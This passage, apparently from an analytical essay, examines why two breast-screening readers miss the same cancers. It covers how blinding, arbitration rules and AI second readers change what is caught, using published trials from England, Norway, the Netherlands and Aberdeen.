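The gain depended heavily on the radiologist. One improved from finding 62.2% of the nodules to 84.5%, while another, who already found 89.2% alone, reached only 90.1%. The scoring may have favoured concurrent reading. Two radiologists read each scan, usually one with a radiographer's marks and one without, and the researchers scored both against the same list of nodules. That list included nodules that a radiographer had spotted and the concurrent reader had accepted, so they counted as misses for a radiologist who overlooked them when working alone. Nodules that everyone overlooked did not count as misses. The trial measured how many nodules radiologists found, most of them about 5 mm across, rather than how many confirmed cancers.

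Whether radiographers still read differently from radiologists probably depends on their training. England's programme has used non-radiologists in double reading since the 1990s, and Imaging Technology News reports that they receive extensive postgraduate training and take part in the same quality assurance as radiologists. This should make them more accurate, but it may also make them miss the same things radiologists miss.

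Choosing which radiologists to pair seems to help less. Dinnes, Moss and colleagues (2001), in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of double reading of mammograms in breast cancer screening*, suggested that a second reader might add most when the two readers have different strengths. Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Radiologists’ Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*, simulated several pairing rules using records from Sweden, England and Norway. Pairing a reader who catches many cancers with one who catches few did no better than random pairing. Pairing readers with similar false-positive rates slightly reduced false alarms, for instance from 5.76% to 5.51% in England, without significantly reducing cancer detection.

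But the simulation could not fully test the idea of different strengths. In the model, the chance that a reader flags a case depends on one number for the reader and one for the case, so readers can differ in how many cancers they catch but not in which cancers they find harder than others.

### Hiding the first reader's decision

Cooper and colleagues found clear signs that seeing the first reader's decision influenced second readers, but mainly when that decision was to recall. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screen, an unblinded second reader agreed 74.7% of the time and a blinded one 69.8%. When the first reader had not recalled her, the second reader did so about 2.3% of the time whether blinded or not, so seeing a "normal" decision did not noticeably discourage second readers from recalling women.

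Blinded second readers, who could not see the first reader's decision, caught 27% of the cancers that first readers had missed, and unblinded ones caught 29%. The correlation between the first and second readers' errors was almost identical in the two groups. Centres that used blinding recalled slightly fewer women after arbitration (3.96% against 4.16%), and a higher share of the women they recalled had cancer (22.1% against 20.6%). In most centres, when an unblinded reader copies a colleague's decision to recall a woman, she goes straight to the clinic without the arbitration that might have spared her the visit.

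The centres chose whether to blind the second reader, which weakens the comparison. Even the first readers recalled fewer women at the blinded centres, and blinding the second reader is very unlikely to have caused all of that difference.

A Dutch study suggests a larger effect. Cooper and colleagues summarise the study, in which Klompenhouwer and colleagues examined a programme that recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. With blinding, sensitivity was 83.1% rather than 75.5%, and 2.6% of women had false positives rather than 2.2%. But the cancer detection rate did not differ significantly, and much of the gap in sensitivity came from a lower rate of interval cancers in the blinded group, 1.5 per 1,000 against 2.1.

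Seniority may matter more than the average effect suggests. In Scotland, de Vries and colleagues found that second readers agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves. The researchers could not tell which second readers had seen the first opinion, but the pattern suggests deference.

Something similar may have happened in Duijm's study. Two of the eight radiologists were breast specialists who supervised the others' quality sessions. They did 22% of the second readings but found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught. As first readers, when they had no colleague's opinion to consult, they were only a little better than average. Duijm and colleagues had no explanation for the difference. The supervisors may have been more willing to contradict a colleague. With so few cancers, it could also be partly luck.

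On this evidence, blinding the second reader to the first reader's decision is worthwhile where it is easy to do. It did not reduce detection in either country, and it prevents at least some copying. But in England it did little or nothing to reduce the number of cancers that both readers missed.

### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

A second reading costs little compared with the rest of a screening programme. In the Netherlands, a screening examination cost €66 in 2014, and Coolen and colleagues put the radiologists' share at less than 10%. If the two readers cost the same, the second adds at most €3,300 per 1,000 women, or roughly €4,000 for each extra cancer found. These figures exclude the cost of examining the six additional women per 1,000 whom the second reader recalled.

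Posso and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about double reading in Barcelona. Their study, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (2016), covered 28,636 mammograms read by four radiologists. According to Coolen and colleagues, the Spanish group found that double reading did not significantly increase detection and concluded that it was not cost-effective. The detection rates were 4.2 to 4.8 cancers per 1,000 women with one reader and 4.6 to 5.2 with two. A difference of 0.4 per 1,000 would be only about 11 cancers in a study of this size, so a real gain could easily have failed to reach statistical significance.

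The more serious objection is overdiagnosis, finding a cancer that would never have caused harm. Some tumours grow so slowly that the woman would have died of something else first. Doctors cannot tell which ones these are, so they treat them all. According to Gommers, estimates vary widely, but up to 10% of the cancers that screening detects are generally thought to be overdiagnosed.

The share could be higher among the cancers that only the second reader finds, because these tend to be less threatening. In Coolen's study, 59% of the extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those that the first readers found. In England, the extra invasive tumours averaged 14.2 mm across, compared with 16.7 mm. When a tumour is small, the second reader may have caught a dangerous cancer early or found one that would have stayed harmless.

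Some of the extra cancers were serious. Yee reports that about 15% of the invasive ones in England were of the highest grade, compared with 21% of those found by first readers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues concluded that the women would have to be followed for longer to determine how valuable the extra detections were.

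## Which errors do human readers miss together?

Most of the cancers that both readers miss leave little or no trace on the X-ray. A second reader often catches what the first missed through a moment's inattention, but is much less help with a faint tumour or with something that neither reader was looking for.

### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers often report how far two readers agree. The raw percentage means little in screening, because two people who each pass almost every woman will agree about almost every woman. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, therefore removes the agreement that chance would produce:

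κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the readers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance.

Suppose two readers each flag 40 of 1,000 women, and 30 of the women are the same. The readers agree about those 30 and about the 950 whom neither flagged, so observed agreement is 98%. By chance, they would both flag 0.16% of the women (0.04²) and both pass 92.16% (0.96²), for an expected agreement of about 92.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.923)/(1 − 0.923), or 0.74.

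Now suppose a second pair of readers produces exactly the same pattern of flags. In each group of 1,000 women, 12 have cancer:

| | Women | Cancers, first pair | Cancers, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readers flag | 30 | 8 | 4 |
| Only one reader flags | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither reader flags | 950 | 2 | 6 |

Kappa counts a shared mistake as agreement, so it is 0.74 for both pairs even though the second pair jointly misses three times as many cancers.

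The best-known agreement studies found that radiologists differ a great deal. In 1994 Elmore and colleagues had ten American radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, 27 of whom had cancer. The median kappa between pairs of readers was 0.47. Individual radiologists wanted immediate further tests for 74% to 96% of the women with cancer, and for 11% to 65% of those without it. In 1996 Beam, Layde and Sullivan tested 108 radiologists on mammograms from 79 women and found that the readers' sensitivities spanned at least 40 percentage points. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* cites studies in which individual sensitivity ranged from 29% to 97%.

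Such differences may only mean that some readers flag more readily than others, so they don't guarantee that double reading helps. The reader who flags less might catch only errors that the other also catches, and so add nothing.

Kappa is more informative when calculated for the cancers alone. If the two readers are equally accurate, it then equals the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.5 for the readers' own decisions in von Euler-Chelpin and colleagues' Danish data.

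### What the earlier mammogram shows

When radiologists re-examine the mammogram taken before an interval cancer, they usually class the cancer as missed, as "minimal signs" (a trace too subtle to justify a recall) or as not visible.

*The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) compared reviews of this kind from many countries. Most classed 20–25% of interval cancers as missed, though the full range was 14% to 35%. In a Spanish review of 1,012 cases, 23% were missed, 17% showed minimal signs and 60% were not visible. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 interval cancers from Norwegian screening with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin layers. The researchers judged that 8 had been missed,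 19 had left faint signs and 19 had shown nothing that called for a recall.

These proportions depend on what the reviewers know. Houssami and Hunter describe an experiment in which Ciatto and colleagues gave six radiologists the same 100 mammograms three times, two weeks apart. Twenty came from women who later had an interval cancer. Each time the radiologists knew more:

| What the radiologists knew | Missed | Minimal signs | Neither |
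|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the interval cancers | 24% | 6% | 70% |
| That they were reviewing interval cancers | 33% | 10% | 57% |
| Also what the mammogram at diagnosis showed | 42% | 20% | 38% |

Knowing the answer raised the share of cancers that the radiologists considered visible from 30% to 62%. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 cancers, and in the first round the individual radiologists' figures for missed cancers ranged from 10% to 40%.

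The share of tumours that were really visible probably lies somewhere in between. Reviewers who know where the tumour was can see significance in a smudge that no screening reader would have acted on. Without that knowledge, they may share the original readers' blind spots.

In a Norwegian study, *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024) asked five outside radiologists to read 110 examinations that screening had already passed, all from women who later had an interval or next-round cancer. The researchers mixed in examinations from women who had no such cancer, and the radiologists did not know which were which. All five scored 53 of the 110 as normal, and at least two flagged 41. But at least two also flagged 43 of 90 examinations from women whose next screen was negative, so a flag was weak evidence of a visible cancer. After the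 five saw the diagnoses and discussed the cases, they classed 18 of the 110 as missed.

### Bad luck or a hard target

Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, measured how often a miss is due to chance. They asked people to look for a letter T among Ls and showed them each display twice. If misses are random, the share of targets that a person misses both times (P12) should equal the product of the two miss rates (P1 × P2). If a person always misses the same targets, P12 should equal the lower of the two rates.

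People missed white letters on a plain grey background almost entirely at random. The researchers then used letters of varying contrast on a mottled background that roughly imitated a mammogram. People still missed the clearer letters mostly at random, but they tended to miss the same faint ones twice.

Li and colleagues treat a share *d* of the targets as impossible for the searcher to find, and assume that the searcher misses the rest at random. Then:

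d = (P12 − P1 × P2) / (1 − P1 − P2 + P12)

They tested one person twice, but the formula can also give a rough estimate for two readers. In the Danish data, the first reader missed 34.4% of the cancers, the second missed 38.4% and both missed 24.9% (144 of 578), which makes *d* about 22%. By this estimate, neither reader could have found about 130 of the 144 cancers they both missed, and only 14 were missed by coincidence. Real cancers don't fall neatly into these two groups, and many of the 130 were probably not visible at all. But a third reader of the same kind would have found few more cancers.

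*Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* (Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe, 2026) attributes repeatable misses to the target itself. In mammography, both the tumour and the surrounding tissue could contribute to such misses.

### Dense tissue and unusual tumours

Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do, and can hide them. The Danish readers graded every woman's breasts on a four-point scale of density, and the published counts allow a breakdown of the joint misses. (The calculation assumes that the consensus discussion never dismissed a cancer that both readers had flagged.)

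| Breast tissue | Cancers | Missed by first reader | Missed by both | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely fat | 113 | 31 | 23 (20%) | 74% |
| Some dense tissue | 245 | 78 | 52 (21%) | 67% |
| Mostly dense | 184 | 70 | 52 (28%) | 74% |
| Very dense | 36 | 20 | 17 (47%) | 85% |

Both readers missed nearly half of the cancers in very dense breasts, and the second reader caught only 3 of the 20 that the first had missed. But few women have such dense breasts, so these cancers made up only 17 of the 144 joint misses.

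Breast density also explains little of the correlation between the readers' misses. If their misses had been independent, both readers would have missed about 76 cancers. If their misses had been independent within each density group, both would have missed about 79, but they actually both missed 144. A finer scale might explain more, since the readers often disagreed about density. Each graded about 35% of the women's breasts as almost entirely fat, but they agreed on that grade for only 28%.

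The type of tumour seems to matter more, although the numbers are small. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, at least one human first reader missed 15 of the 95 cancers. The missed cancers included 4 of the 7 that appeared as an asymmetry, an area denser than the matching part of the other breast, but only 7 of the 68 that appeared as a simple mass. They also included 6 of the 15 lobular cancers, which often spread in thin strands without forming a distinct lump. Among the 538 British interval cancers that Houssami and Hunter describe, 47% of the missed cancers were lobular, compared with 20% of the others.

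Sometimes another reader can find a tumour that several others missed. In *The diagnostic value of contrast-enhanced 2D mammography in everyday clinical use*, three readers examined mammograms taken after an injection of contrast dye, and all three missed the same two cancers. One was a 7 mm mucinous cancer that the radiologist on duty had found on the same images. The other was a 10 mm lobular cancer that was found only on an MRI scan.

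### Looking and judging

All British breast screening readers must take part in PERFORMS, which tests them on sets of difficult cases (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*). Chen, Dong and Gale (2014), in *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme*, analysed three sets of 120 cases, which 723, 726 and 687 people had read. Average cancer detection was 82%, 86% and 93% respectively.

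Overall, the readers failed to recall 16% of the malignant cases. They called 11.5% normal and 4.1% benign, so in nearly three quarters of the misses they reported no abnormality. The researchers concluded that readers missed most of these cases because they didn't see the abnormality, rather than because they saw it and misjudged it.

About 700 people read each case, so the share who miss a particular cancer directly estimates its θ, the difficulty function. The average miss rate doesn't show how much the misses cluster on the same cancers, so two readers could both miss anywhere from 2.6% to 16% of them. The top of that range is unlikely because the readers made errors on many of the cases, but PERFORMS would have to publish a miss rate for each cancer to pin down the figure.

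Li and colleagues describe an older classification, based on eye tracking, of three ways a reader can miss a tumour. In a search error, the reader's eyes never come near the tumour. In a recognition error, they pass over it without the reader noticing it. In a decision error, the reader looks at it for some time and dismisses it. A reader in a PERFORMS test could answer "normal" after any of these errors.

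Double reading should help with search errors, because a second reader's eyes will take a different path across the image. It probably helps less when both readers look straight at a faint distortion, because two people with the same training are more likely to make the same mistake.

### Rare targets

Screening readers see only a few cancers among hundreds of normal examinations, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, describe the original experiment, in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. Later work suggests that people searching for rare targets stop looking sooner and need more evidence before they report one.

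Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months so that only about 1% of the examinations showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, they missed 12% of the same cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, 7 were found by all six radiologists in the later reading, and each of the other 8 was found by at least one.

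The two settings differed in other ways, and the radiologists may have been more alert because they knew it was a test. But each of the 15 cancers was visible to a radiologist. A cancer's θ therefore depends partly on working conditions, which both readers share in double reading.

Laboratory tests of whether a partner helps have given conflicting results. In *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* (2010), people looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. They missed 18% of the weapons when half the bags contained one and 40% when 1% did. If two people each missed 40% independently, both would miss 16%, but pairs did only slightly better than single searchers. Chen and Howe report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) that earlier work by Wolfe's group had also found that a pair missed no fewer targets than its better member alone.

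Kunar and colleagues found a large benefit from pairing readers. Their students searched 1,000 mammograms, 20 of which contained an added mass. Students searching alone missed a larger share of the masses when masses were rare than when they were common. When two students searched in separate rooms and a report from either one counted, no pair missed a mass.

Unlike Wolfe's observers, these students could correct a mistaken key press, and they were looking for masses that were easy to recognise once someone looked at them. The second difference fits Li and colleagues' finding that people miss clear targets mostly at random. A second reader can therefore probably catch many of the conspicuous tumours that the first reader misses because tumours are rare, but fewer of the faint ones.

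Shared tiredness does not seem to be an important cause. Kunar and colleagues also had some pairs of students read the images in opposite orders, so that the two would not be tired on the same images, and this made no difference. Reading in opposite orders also did not raise cancer detection in a large clinical trial by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, although the batches in that trial had only about 40 cases.

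Two radiologists may both miss the same unusual signs because neither has had much practice with them. Architectural distortion, where the tissue looks pulled out of shape, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms, according to *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*. The paper analysed millions of searches in a phone game about airport security and found that players were very poor at spotting the rarest items.

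Chen and Howe tried replacing the second searcher with planted targets. One person searched each image, and the planted targets raised the share of images containing a target to 44%. Compared with having two people search when 4% of images contained a target, this seemed to produce more finds but also more false alarms. They found no convincing evidence that it made people better at telling targets from everything else.

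### Stopping early and missing the unexpected

Readers sometimes stop looking once they have found something, an error that radiologists call satisfaction of search. *Why we still miss breast cancers* illustrates it with a cancer that a reader overlooked in one breast after finding an abnormality in the other. In 1990 Berbaum and colleagues tested the effect by adding artificial nodules to chest X-rays, and found that radiologists became worse at detecting the abnormalities already there.

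A second reader may not help much, because an obvious first finding is likely to distract both readers. In breast screening this does limited harm, since the first finding usually leads to a recall and more imaging. Text review has no such follow-up. The Latham & Watkins lawyers who fixed a citation's page numbers but not its title may have been distracted in this way.

People can also overlook something large because they are looking for something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules on CT scans. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

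Each radiologist had about an 83% chance of missing that gorilla (θ ≈ 0.83), so two with the same instructions would both miss it about 69% of the time, and all three of a group of three about 58%. Adding one reader to look for anything other than nodules would probably have helped more than adding several to look for nodules.

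## What happens when reviewers disagree?

A finding that only one reviewer reports starts as a minority opinion. A radiologist who reported the gorilla, for example, would have been outnumbered by colleagues who had not noticed it. The rule for settling disagreements therefore determines how many of a second reviewer's additional findings are kept.

### Four decision rules

An organisation can act on a flag from either reviewer, act only if both flag the item, follow the majority of three reviewers, or send disagreements to an arbitrator. To compare these rules, suppose reviewers of kind A from the earlier example check 1,000 statements, of which 80 contain an easy error and 20 a hard one. Each reviewer misses 5% of the easy errors and 90% of the hard ones. Each also wrongly flags 10% of the 900 sound statements, independently of the other reviewers.

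| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sound statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 78% | 90% | 90 |
| Either of two reviewers flags | 84% | 81% | 171 |
| Both of two reviewers flag | 72% | 99% | 9 |
| Majority of three | 80% | 97% | 25 |
| Two reviewers, with a third settling disagreements | 80% | 97% | 25 |

The last two rules give the same result because a third vote matters only when the other two reviewers disagree. Arbitration takes less work, since the third reviewer reads only about 173 of the 1,000 statements. It also does better than a single reviewer on both measures, which helps explain why it is popular in screening.

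A reviewer of kind B misses 25% of the easy errors but only 10% of the hard ones. If a reviewer of this kind replaces one of the pair, and a flag from either reviewer is enough, the mixed pair catches 97 of the 100 errors, compared with 84 for two reviewers of kind A. The mixed pair loses almost all of this advantage if another reviewer of kind A settles disagreements, catching only 81 errors, compared with 80 for two reviewers of kind A under the same rule. This is because B is the only one of the pair to flag about 16 of the 20 hard errors, and the arbitrator, who misses 90% of hard errors, upholds fewer than 2 of those flags.

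The arbitrator in this example judges each statement from scratch. A real arbitrator knows that a colleague flagged a possible error, and usually where, which should make a hard error easier to recognise.

### What human arbitrators keep and dismiss

Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues reviewed 26 breast screening studies for *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus* (2017). Single arbitrators recalled between 27% and 50% of the women whose cases they judged. Arbitration cut recalls by 18% to 41% compared with recalling every woman whom either reader flagged. The highest figure came from a four-month study with one arbitrator, who had more than 30 years of experience. Every arrangement dismissed some cancers, but only twelve of the studies gave any information about interval cancers.

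Five studies show how much the results vary with the person or group that decides:

- Martiniussen and colleagues recorded the outcomes of consensus discussions in Norway.
- In Dublin, Healy and colleagues examined 187,333 screens from 2010 to 2014. AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* describes the regular meetings at which three to five radiologists settled disagreements.
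- Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004), in *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands*, followed a panel of three radiologists, any one of whom could have the woman recalled. The panel saw only the cases that the two readers had failed to settle between themselves.
- In a British study by James and Cornford, which Hackney and colleagues summarise, a third reader decided alone.
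- Coolen, Lameijer and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporation of the technologist’s opinion for arbitration of discrepant assessments among radiologists*, worked out what would have happened in a Dutch programme if the technologist who first read the images had held the casting vote. This amounts to a majority of three.

| Who decided | Disputed cases | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled | Cancers among those dismissed |
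|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, readers in discussion | 35,818 | 8,810 | 697 | 340 |
| Dublin, panel of three to five | 2,565 | about 1,030 | 108 | 20 |
| Netherlands, panel in which any member could recall | 183 | 89 | 20 | 3 |
| Britain, one arbitrator | 240 | 112 | 13 | 5 |
| Netherlands, technologist's casting vote | 998 | 337 | 40 | 60 |

The Dublin meetings had good results. They spared about 60% of the women a recall, and the women they did recall accounted for 9.4% of all the cancers the centre found. According to Radiology Business' *More proof that US radiologists must abandon the ‘single-reader paradigm’*, 12 of the 1,285 women who returned for a later screen had cancer at the disputed site, and there were eight interval cancers. But the centre documented interval cancers poorly, so the true total is probably higher than 20.

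The Norwegian figure of 340 is too high as a count of wrongly dismissed cancers, because it includes every cancer that appeared within two years, even those unrelated to the original flag. If the dismissed women had developed cancer at the same rate as women whom both readers passed, there would have been about 150 cases anyway. That leaves about 190, or roughly one in five of the cancers that only one reader had flagged. An earlier Norwegian review of women whom the clinic had recalled and cleared leads to a similar estimate. In 43% of those who later had an interval cancer, the cancer was the finding that had led to the recall. Applying that share to the 340 gives about 150 wrongly dismissed cancers.

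The technologists' vote would have been little better than chance. They had flagged 40% of the cancers on which the radiologists disagreed, but also 33% of the false alarms. This count is the most complete of the five because the programme recalled all 998 women and so learned whether each one had cancer. The technologists had given their opinions before either radiologist read the images, so, like the arbitrator in the worked example, they had not been shown the suspicious area. The panels knew where to look, which may be why they kept more of the cancers.

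Even a radiologist who knows which cases are in dispute can dismiss many cancers. Hackney and colleagues describe another Dutch study, in which a third radiologist judged disputed cases from a programme that had recalled all of them. When the second reader was blinded, arbitration would have cut the recall rate from 3.4% to 2.2%, but it would also have lowered sensitivity from 83.2% to 76.0%. The programme achieved the same 76.0% with unblinded reading and no arbitration, so arbitration would have erased all of the apparent gain in sensitivity from blinding.

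Arbitration would have reduced sensitivity less if it had been limited to disputed findings of low suspicion. Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues tested this approach in the same programme in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*. Under blinded reading, the recall rate would have fallen to 2.8%, half the reduction from arbitrating all disputed findings, while sensitivity would have fallen only to 81.2%. The arbitrator's decisions did not affect anyone's care in either analysis, and people may judge differently when they do.

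### How arbitrators come to dismiss a cancer

In breast cancer screening, consensus panels are more likely to dismiss a case when only one of the two readers flagged it. Hofvind, Geller and colleagues (2009), in *Screening-detected breast cancers*, analysed more than a million Norwegian screens and found that consensus meetings dismissed 67% of the cases flagged by one reader, compared with 18% of those flagged by both. However, according to Hackney and colleagues, a Norwegian meeting could not dismiss a finding that a reader had scored 3 or higher out of 5 unless that reader agreed.

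Most lone flags are false alarms, so giving them less weight is reasonable, but a dismissed flag still indicates a higher risk that something was missed. *Film reading in the East Midlands Breast Screening Programme* (Jenkins, Murphy and colleagues, 2014) examined interval cancers among 268,067 women. The rate was 2.9 per 1,000 among women whom both readers had passed, and 6.1 to 7.7 per 1,000 where at least one reader had wanted a recall. In Norway, too, the odds of a later cancer were two to three times higher after a dismissal than after two normal readings.

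Garnett, in *Misinterpreted Interval Arbitration Cancers*, examined mistaken dismissals at a large English screening unit. Only 37 of 6,071 arbitrations, or 0.6%, ended in an interval cancer. The arbitrators had often compared the mammograms with earlier ones and concluded that little had changed. In other cases, a distortion showed clearly in one view but not in the other, and the panel attributed it to the woman's position in the machine. Two of the cancers dismissed this way were of the highest grade.

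Discussion also has risks. Hackney and colleagues cite research on groups in which one dominant member sways the decision, or people say what they think the others want to hear. To avoid these problems, researchers in one of the reviewed studies counted votes instead of discussing disputed cases. Many British centres prefer panels because they believe a group will miss fewer cancers than a single arbitrator, but the review found no study comparing the two.

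### One human and an AI system against two humans

Warren and colleagues tested what happens to disagreements when an AI system replaces one of the two readers. They took past examinations of 50,000 women from two London screening centres and analysed 45,602 of them. Most of those excluded were women whose examinations the AI system could not handle, such as women with implants. Within 39 months of the screen, 723 of the women analysed were diagnosed with cancer: 352 had screen-detected cancers, 136 interval cancers and 235 next-round cancers.

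In the human arm, the researchers used the two readers' original decisions. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the decision of Google's AI system. They then followed each centre's own arbitration rule.

Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases from both arms afresh. Each pair looked at the current mammograms and any earlier ones before seeing the opinions. In the AI arm, boxes on the images marked areas the system had flagged as suspicious, without a score for how suspicious each one was. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI for this work before. The developer trained the readers with a ten-minute video and 100 cases that showed the AI system's decision beside the correct answer.

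In the table, "before" means that a flag from either reader counted:

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, screen-detected cancers | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
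| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 124 of the interval and next-round cancers, 73 more than the human arm's 51. After arbitration, the AI arm's count was 31, only 10 more than the human arm's 21. As in the worked example, the new kind of reader caught many more problems, but the arbitrators dismissed most of the extra catches.

The arbitrators also reduced the number of false alarms in the AI arm from about 5,300 to about 1,400. The finished process was no worse than two human readers on either measure, within the five-point margin the researchers had set in advance. It needed 46% fewer screen readings, after allowing for the women whom the AI system could not assess. Extra arbitration offset some of that saving. The share of women whose cases went to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements,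 and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the one that arbitrated every proposed recall. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, the researchers estimated that the overall saving in reading time was 36% and 44%. But the AI system's ability to flag cancers years earlier made almost no difference to the women's results.

Some of the loss was not a reaction to AI. In the human arm, the arbitrators dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers that the real programme had found. The original process had recalled all of these women, so a different pair of people reached a different decision from the same images and opinions.

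### Did the arbitrators share the original readers' blind spots?

In the AI arm, the arbitrators overruled the AI system's correct recalls of 93 women. Of these women, 13 had screen-detected cancers, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had next-round cancers. An obvious explanation is that the arbitrators, who had the same training as the original readers, could not see what those readers had missed.

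Much of the evidence fits this explanation. People had missed or dismissed 80 of the 93 cancers at the original screen. The arbitrators in the AI arm kept 93% of the flagged cancers that the original process had found, but dismissed 75% of those it had not found (the interval and next-round cancers). They dismissed almost the same share of the AI system's false alarms (2,307 of 3,124, or 74%), so they seem to have been unable to tell these cancers from harmless tissue.

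The locations of the AI system's marks weaken the case considerably. For 84 of the 93 women, specialists had recorded where the cancer was:

| What the AI system had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other places | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

In the 36 women with only a wrong mark, the arbitrators were right to reject the mark, because the tissue inside it was harmless. The AI system was right that these women had cancer, but only by luck. It marked something in 7% of the women without cancer, so chance alone would produce about 26 such "catches" among the 371 interval and next-round cancers.

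A shared blind spot can therefore explain at most 48 of the 84 dismissals. The number may be lower because the specialists who recorded the locations knew where each cancer had later appeared, so a box in the right place does not prove that the earlier image showed anything a person could have recognised.

The arbitrators could also compare the new mammogram with any earlier ones, which the AI system could not do. About three quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about half of all the arbitrated cases in the AI arm. In roughly two thirds of the overruled cases with earlier images, the arbitrators said that these images had changed their decision. A suspicious patch that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless. Yet Garnett's audit found that the same reasoning had led human panels working without AI to dismiss cancers. The original readers would normally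 have had the earlier images too, so arbitrators may sometimes repeat a colleague's mistake because the same images falsely reassure them both.

Distrust of the AI system may also have contributed. The arbitrators were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of the AI arm's arbitrated cases overall. By the end of the study, 15 of the 21 who answered a survey "somewhat trusted" it, and only five trusted it more than that. In the human arm, arbitrators kept 41% of the flagged interval and next-round cancers, compared with 25% in the AI arm. That gap could reflect distrust, misplaced boxes or the faintness of the cancers that only the AI system flagged. The study cannot separate these causes because the arbitrators always knew which opinion came from the AI system.

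Shared blind spots could plausibly explain perhaps half of the overruled cancers. For most of the others, the AI system had given the arbitrators no good reason to recall the woman.

### Reviewing AI flags after the normal decision

The London arbitrators were judging old cases, but readers in Aberdeen reviewed an AI system's flags while they could still call the woman back. The GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, covered 10,889 women screened in 2023. Readers who could not see the AI system's opinion found 106 cancers through routine double reading and arbitration.

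The AI system could affect the outcome only when it recommended a recall and the routine process had not. That happened in 1,345 cases, about one woman in eight. Two or three senior readers then looked at the areas it had marked, with instructions to recall women even for subtle changes that might point to cancer. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer, which raised the total number of cancers found by 10.4%. That rate of one cancer in five recalls was about the same as for the centre's routine recalls.

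Four of the 11 cancers had already been through arbitration. A human reader had presumably flagged those women, and the arbitrator had dismissed the flag. The AI system's flag led to the dismissed concern being reviewed again. Both human readers had cleared the other seven women, but the senior readers accepted the AI system's flag once they looked at the marked area. In these cases, at least, people could recognise a cancer that their colleagues had overlooked.

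The senior readers settled 63% of the cases within 30 seconds and tended to take longer over the women they recalled. When they dismissed a flag, the most common reason (54%) was that the area had not changed notably since an earlier mammogram. In another 30% of dismissals, the marked area looked benign, and in 7% it was a calcified blood vessel. A stricter setting on the AI system would have cut the number of flags by a third, to 896, and still have led to the detection of 10 of the 11 cancers.

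Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 women whom the reviewers did not recall had cancer, because the three-year follow-up is not available. In the London study, about 4% of the AI recalls that arbitrators overruled were in women with cancer. At that rate, about 50 of the Aberdeen women would have cancer. The true number is probably lower, because the Aberdeen system flagged a larger share of women. In some of the women who do have cancer, it will turn out to be somewhere the AI system had not marked.

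## Do AI systems and human readers miss the same cases?

AI systems and human readers miss many of the same cancers, though the overlap is smaller than between two human readers. In a large British comparison, second human readers caught about 11% of the cancers that first readers had missed, and an AI system caught about 27%. But doctors diagnosed most of the extra cancers the AI system caught only months or years later, and nobody knows how many a clinic could have confirmed at the time.

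### Replacing the second reader with AI

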